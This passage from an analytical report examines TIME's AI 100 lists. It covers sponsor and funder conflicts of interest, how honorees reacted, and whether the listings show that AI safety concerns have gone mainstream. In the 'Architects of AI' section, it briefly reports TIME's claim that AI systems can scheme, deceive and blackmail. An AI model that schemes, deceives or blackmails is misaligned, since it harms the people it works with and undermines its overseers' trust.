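TIME could have justified choosing Kumar without the sponsorship. Cognizant employs about 356,000 people in a line of work that AI could largely automate, and TIME's *Ravi Kumar S* (2026) presents him as an important voice on how governments should respond to that automation. He argues that tax systems make it cheaper to invest in machines than to employ people, and wants higher taxes on capital and lower taxes on payroll so that companies have a reason to keep their workers. This makes him an interesting choice, since his own business depends on selling AI projects. But hundreds of large companies are adopting AI, and an editor could have made a similar case for many of their chief executives.

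The profile does not mention that Cognizant sponsored the dinner. TIME disclosed Benioff's connection when it profiled a Salesforce scientist, and a profile of a sponsor's chief executive seems to call for the same disclosure, which would have taken only a line. The order of events is the closest thing to evidence that money and a place on the list were connected, but it doesn't prove why TIME chose Kumar, because a company busy with AI is more likely both to sponsor an AI dinner and to have an influential chief executive.

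Meta's case looks similar. It presented the 2023 dinner and Mark Zuckerberg joined the list in 2024, but the heads of Google and Microsoft also joined that year.

The State of AI is the only critic that examined the sponsors at any length. It reported seeing no evidence that they influenced the choice of names, but argued that TIME has built a business on bringing the AI industry together and that the list supplies the guests. In 2026 TIME also held AI events in Davos, Cannes and New York, and it plans a leadership forum in Washington for 2027. On this account, the business could affect the list without anyone behaving improperly, because editors who need executives to come to dinner have a reason to choose people who will come and to write about them politely.

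That incentive should work against AI safety figures, if it has any effect, because most of them work for nonprofits, universities or governments, which rarely sponsor dinners. TIME has nevertheless invited critics of the industry. The announced speakers for 2024 included Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Elizabeth Kelly of the US AI Safety Institute.

That same week, after the 2024 dinner, TIME moderated talks at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, and planned to hand out a special edition of the TIME100 AI issue there. The speakers included Kak, Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, and Daniela Amodei, whose company Salesforce had funded. TIME named the conference in its press release but did not explain that the magazine's owner runs Salesforce.

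### Reporters paid by the Tarbell Fellowship

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit that makes grants for individual stories about AI and runs a fellowship that supports reporters in newsrooms for up to two years. A significant part of its money comes from Open Philanthropy, the EA-aligned funder now called Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The concern is that donors who believe AI could be catastrophic are paying journalists who might help decide whom the public takes seriously.

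At least one Tarbell fellow, Will Henshall, wrote for the list. Henshall, a fellow at TIME in 2023, wrote the first edition's profiles of Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the investor Daniel Gross and the drug-discovery executive Andrew Hopkins. He also co-wrote the Amodeis' profile with Perrigo. In total, he worked on five of the 47 entries for leaders and innovators, while Andrew R. Chow wrote 15. Neither category contained a safety figure under the rule used in this report, so these profiles are weak evidence of whether the fellowship helped such people. The Amodei profile is the most sensitive because both Salesforce and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

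TIME's author page for Tharin Pillay, a more recent fellow, describes him as "currently supported by the Tarbell Fellowship" but does not show that he wrote for the list.

The most aggressive case against Tarbell is Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a partisan article that calls the program an "influence operation". It names TIME among the newsrooms that have taken fellows, but doesn't discuss the TIME100 AI. The $7,600 is the average Tarbell pays journalists for each article it funds, with some grants reaching $20,000. Because these payments are for individual stories, they don't show what a fellow at TIME earned or what a list profile cost, and Dossier doesn't compare them with the time and expense of the reporting. Its long account of Moskovitz's donations to Democrats has no clear bearing on AI coverage.

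Dossier has a better argument about how Tarbell chooses what to fund. According to the article, Tarbell promises that donors have no involvement in the journalism, that independent judges score applications, that its staff neither see nor shape a story before publication, and that each funded piece carries a disclosure. But when the judges disagree, Tarbell's staff decide who gets the money. A rule against editing doesn't stop an organization from influencing coverage through its choice of which reporters and ideas to fund. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's complaint that reporters leave out the donors behind AI safety also has some force, since most readers won't connect a disclosure that names Tarbell with Open Philanthropy.

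How far this applies to the list depends on who chose the names. TIME's reporters helped gather nominations, so a fellow could have suggested people, but senior editors led the selection. The magazine's interest in catastrophic risk predates the list and was probably as much a reason for taking a Tarbell fellow as a result of having one. TIME discloses Pillay's funding on his author page. It does not appear to have published a policy on which subjects its funded fellows may cover or on their part in choosing honorees.

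When TIME put Tuna on the 2024 list, she was president of Open Philanthropy, which had given money to a program that paid TIME reporters. She was a reasonable choice, but the connection deserved disclosure as much as Salesforce's investment in Anthropic did.

Pillay's recent work doesn't fit Dossier's picture of funded reporters turning out stories about the apocalypse. None of the 15 latest headlines on his author page, from October 2025 to June 2026, is about human extinction. They cover subjects such as chatbots' personalities, a bill to keep minors off chatbots, why the best AI models are bad at Pokémon, and a TIME100 dinner where panelists discussed a collaboration between Microsoft and Ralph Lauren.

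## How did honorees respond, and does a place on the list make AI safety mainstream?

Most honorees who commented publicly welcomed their place on the list and then discussed their own work. Safety organizations wrote very little about it. Timnit Gebru's tweet about "some of the worst people" is the only known public criticism of the choices by an honoree. The lists are weaker evidence that AI safety has become mainstream than they first appear, because TIME picks people for their influence and has helped make some of them influential.

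### What honorees and their employers wrote

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which Dan Hendrycks directs, marked the first list with one item in its online newsroom. *TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023) contains only a title, a date and a link to the magazine, with no comment from Hendrycks. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, waited eleven days, then posted short extracts from TIME's profiles of Russell and of Hendrycks, a Berkeley graduate, and added no opinion.

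AI ethics critics said more about being listed, or at least their employers published more of what they said. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor both called the listing an honor, according to Rouse (2023), writing for the Princeton technology policy center that Narayanan directs. Narayanan was glad they had contributed to public debate without cutting back on research. Kapoor thanked the 13,000 readers of *AI Snake Oil*, the newsletter the two had started a year before to debunk exaggerated claims about AI. He also said that conversations which had interested only researchers two years earlier had now reached journalists, policymakers and the public. He meant the whole debate about AI rather than the part that concerns catastrophe, but his remark comes close to saying that his subject had gone mainstream.

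Abeba Birhane, who audits the datasets used to train AI models, said in a statement published by Trinity College Dublin that she was "extremely thrilled" to join scholars whose work she admired. She also said there was so much noise about generative AI that it was hard to tell hype from reality, and she thought the lawsuits over data harvesting might lead to more responsible data collection.

In 2024 the AI Now Institute was "excited" to announce that its co-executive director, Amba Kak, was on the list, and it thanked its collaborators for promoting technology that serves more than "the bottom lines of Big Tech". Several heads of Big Tech companies were on the same list, but the institute criticized only the companies and did not complain about TIME. Its 2025 announcement, for chief AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf, was shorter and contained no similar criticism. In both years the institute described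 the list with the same sentence, about people "advancing major conversations about how AI is reshaping the world", which reads like wording from TIME's publicity.

Companies do the same thing on a larger scale. The State of AI observed that the robot maker AGIBOT and the image library Shutterstock had full press releases out, with quotes from executives, by lunchtime on the day of the 2026 list. The releases had obviously been written beforehand. Organizations normally announce awards warmly, so a warm announcement reveals little about what the honoree thinks of the list or of the other people on it.

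No honoree appears to have publicly declined a place or attacked the magazine in a statement. According to Jacobs, TIME interviewed nearly all of the people on the first list, so most of them had cooperated before it came out, though agreeing to an interview doesn't mean they approved of the result. No statement has turned up from most of the safety figures, so their opinion of the list is unknown. University press offices routinely write up this sort of news and small nonprofits often don't have one, so the bare link from CAIS, compared with Trinity's notice, is weak evidence of indifference.

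### The listing as a credential

Biographies have kept mentioning the listing after news coverage of it faded. In its biography of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute credits him with helping to introduce the risk of extinction from AI to mainstream audiences. The next sentence notes that he appeared on TIME's 2023 list, which serves as support for that claim.

The publisher Hachette's biography of Yudkowsky puts TIME's list first among the signs of his public standing, ahead of a New York Times feature on twelve figures behind modern AI, a Washington Post article on the field's "rival factions", a TED main-stage talk, and nearly 200,000 followers on X. The listing probably helps Yudkowsky, who has no degree, more than Russell, who has a chair at Berkeley. Neither biography mentions Yudkowsky's TIME essay, although it prompted a question at the White House, which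 is a more concrete sign of influence than a place on the list.

AI ethics critics use the listing in the same way. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, includes it in *Emily M. Bender*, its biography of the linguist, alongside her fellowship of the American Association for the Advancement of Science and her service on the board of a scholarly association. Anyone who took the listing as support for Yudkowsky's forecast would also have to take it as support for Bender's very different concerns.

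### The case that AI safety has become mainstream

The editor's letters are the best evidence for this claim. In the 2023 letter, Jacobs mentioned Yudkowsky's essay and the statement on extinction risk before introducing the list, and called the honorees "a map of the relationships and power centers" behind AI. By putting Yudkowsky and Hendrycks on that map, TIME treated them as participants in the contest over AI, whereas a newspaper might have quoted them as outside commentators.

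In its letter a year later, TIME mentioned the safety concerns of "many" honorees right after describing the departure of OpenAI's safety leaders. It also singled out Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists, who had called for an international body to regulate AI. TIME (2025) wrote in that year's letter that warnings about AI had multiplied as the technology entered people's lives more quickly.

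The meaning of "safety" was also becoming looser. TIME's press release for the 2024 list described a group of honorees as focused on "AI ethics, bias, and safety". The group included Katja Grace, a safety figure by any definition. It also included Silvio Savarese of Salesforce and Rohit Prasad, who was in charge of building artificial general intelligence at Amazon, the kind of system that worries people like Grace. If Grace and Prasad both count as working on safety, the popularity of the word is poor evidence that people accept the warnings about AI.

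The 2026 list is stronger evidence that AI safety is mainstream because some of the critics on it have political power. According to The State of AI, Jacobs wrote in that year's letter about a growing coalition of politicians and advocates, naming Bernie Sanders, Liz Shuler and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Sanders's opposition to superintelligence is fully a safety position, and as a senator he can introduce bills.

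Max Tegmark's entry points the same way. His Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a pause in 2023, called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence. He told TIME (2026) that he had seen more change in American policymaking in the past three months than in the past decade, and that there was "massive opposition" to building AI that people don't know how to control. As a campaigner, Tegmark has reason to say that his cause is winning, but TIME also reported in its own voice that lawmakers were responding to public concern with legislation. AI companies had changed less. The best grade on his institute's latest safety index was a C+, for Anthropic.

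It is less clear that this coalition formed around AI safety. TIME's profile of Tegmark said "AI safety" might become a hot issue in the midterm elections because of job security, data center construction, and children's use of AI. None of these is a fear of catastrophe. Reuters described Gordon-Levitt as campaigning to protect creators and to give artists and the public more say in how companies develop AI.

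Earlier in the year, Jacobs (2026) made a similar argument in a letter for a cover titled "People vs. AI". The United States had about 4,000 data centers, with nearly 3,000 more on the way, and he wrote that fear of their effects had already begun to shape elections in Georgia, Virginia and elsewhere. He wondered whether a new political movement was about to emerge. He also quoted the political scientist Rebecca Lissner, who warned that Americans' worries about what AI would do to the economy, politics and human relationships could combine into a "potent populist political force". Safety figures have gained powerful allies, but many of those allies took up the subject because of other grievances, and it is hard to say how many would stay if those grievances were settled.

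### The "Architects of AI"

TIME's choice for 2025 Person of the Year is the most obvious evidence against the claim. That December, the magazine gave the title to the "Architects of AI", whom it described as the "individuals who imagined, designed, and built AI" (Catalini, 2025, *Time names ‘Architects of AI’ as its 2025 Person of the Year*). One of the two covers imitated a famous photograph of construction workers having lunch on a steel beam, with Mark Zuckerberg, Lisa Su, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Fei-Fei Li in their place. None of the ten safety figures from the 2023 list was among them. The closest to a safety figure was Amodei, who was included as the head of a company.

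In the accompanying essay, TIME (2025) wrote that the debate about using AI responsibly "gave way to a sprint to deploy it as fast as possible". The reporters also noted that AI systems can scheme, deceive and blackmail, and might eventually outcompete humans, as if a more advanced species were about to colonize the earth. But Jacobs, explaining the choice, wrote that there would be "no turning back or opting out". Yudkowsky, Tegmark and Sanders all reject that claim, since each thinks governments can and should stop companies from building superintelligence.

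In one respect, Person of the Year is a better test than the lists because TIME has to make a single choice, and the editors chose the builders of AI. The lists have a hundred places and separate categories, so TIME can include both the builders and the people who want to stop them without deciding who matters more. But the award goes to whoever most shaped the past year's headlines, and eight months later TIME was writing about a coalition against the industry. TIME's emphasis follows the news, so neither the award nor the later coverage is a settled judgment about AI safety.

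The choice annoyed a lot of people. The New Daily's *Critics angry over Time’s 2025 ‘person of the year’* (2025) reports that critics found it ironic for journalists to celebrate an industry that could take their jobs, and that some American conservatives argued for Charlie Kirk, the activist who was killed that year. Mediaite's *Time Magazine Skewered Over ‘Person of the Year’ Reveal* (2025) reports that the cover also drew a lot of ridicule online.

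Other reports were calmer. DW pointed out that Hitler and Stalin had received the title, and that TIME itself had discussed AI's environmental impact and its use to replace human labor and art. Deseret News (2025) noted that governments were struggling to keep up with the technology. Thomas Husson, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, was talking about AI products when he told the Associated Press that the choice made sense because 2025 was the year a critical mass of consumers came to see AI as part of their "mainstream lives".

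The reported complaints were about jobs, taste and rival candidates. Nobody in these accounts objected that TIME had left safety researchers off the cover. The backlash is therefore decent evidence that many people resent the AI industry. Safety figures may benefit from that resentment, but it isn't evidence that the public agrees with them.

### Why the inference from the lists is weak

"Mainstream" can mean that many people have heard of an idea or that many people accept it. A place on the list is relevant only to the first meaning. TIME included Yudkowsky, for example, but its profile of him was unflattering.

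Even as a measure of attention, the list isn't independent of TIME. The magazine's September profile of Yudkowsky accurately cited the White House question as a sign of his reach. But that question resulted from an essay TIME itself had published in March, so the magazine had given him some of the influence it was recognizing.

TIME's reliance on recommendations from established people, which The State of AI criticized, also makes the list harder to interpret. TIME consulted the 2023 honorees about the 2024 list, so ten safety figures could suggest colleagues, as could thirteen ethics critics and a larger number of company heads. TIME hasn't published who recommended whom, so the addition of safety figures in 2024 could reflect growing respect for safety research or just good connections among safety researchers.

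According to the same commentary, recognition also comes well after the work, and whoever matters most in 2027 is probably unknown to editors who begin by asking prominent people for names. Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of AI for about two decades before he appeared on a TIME list. The audience for that writing changed in 2023, after ChatGPT. Because of this delay, a list may miss researchers whose ideas are already spreading and may keep honoring people whose influence has peaked.

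Government actions are better evidence of AI safety's standing than places on the list. The American government's decision to create the AI Safety Institute, for example, shows more than TIME's decision to list its director, Elizabeth Kelly, which NIST announced in 2024. In 2026 TIME listed Arvind Raman of the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Someone comparing the two lists could easily miss that the government had dropped "safety" from the name, because both include an American official in much the same job.
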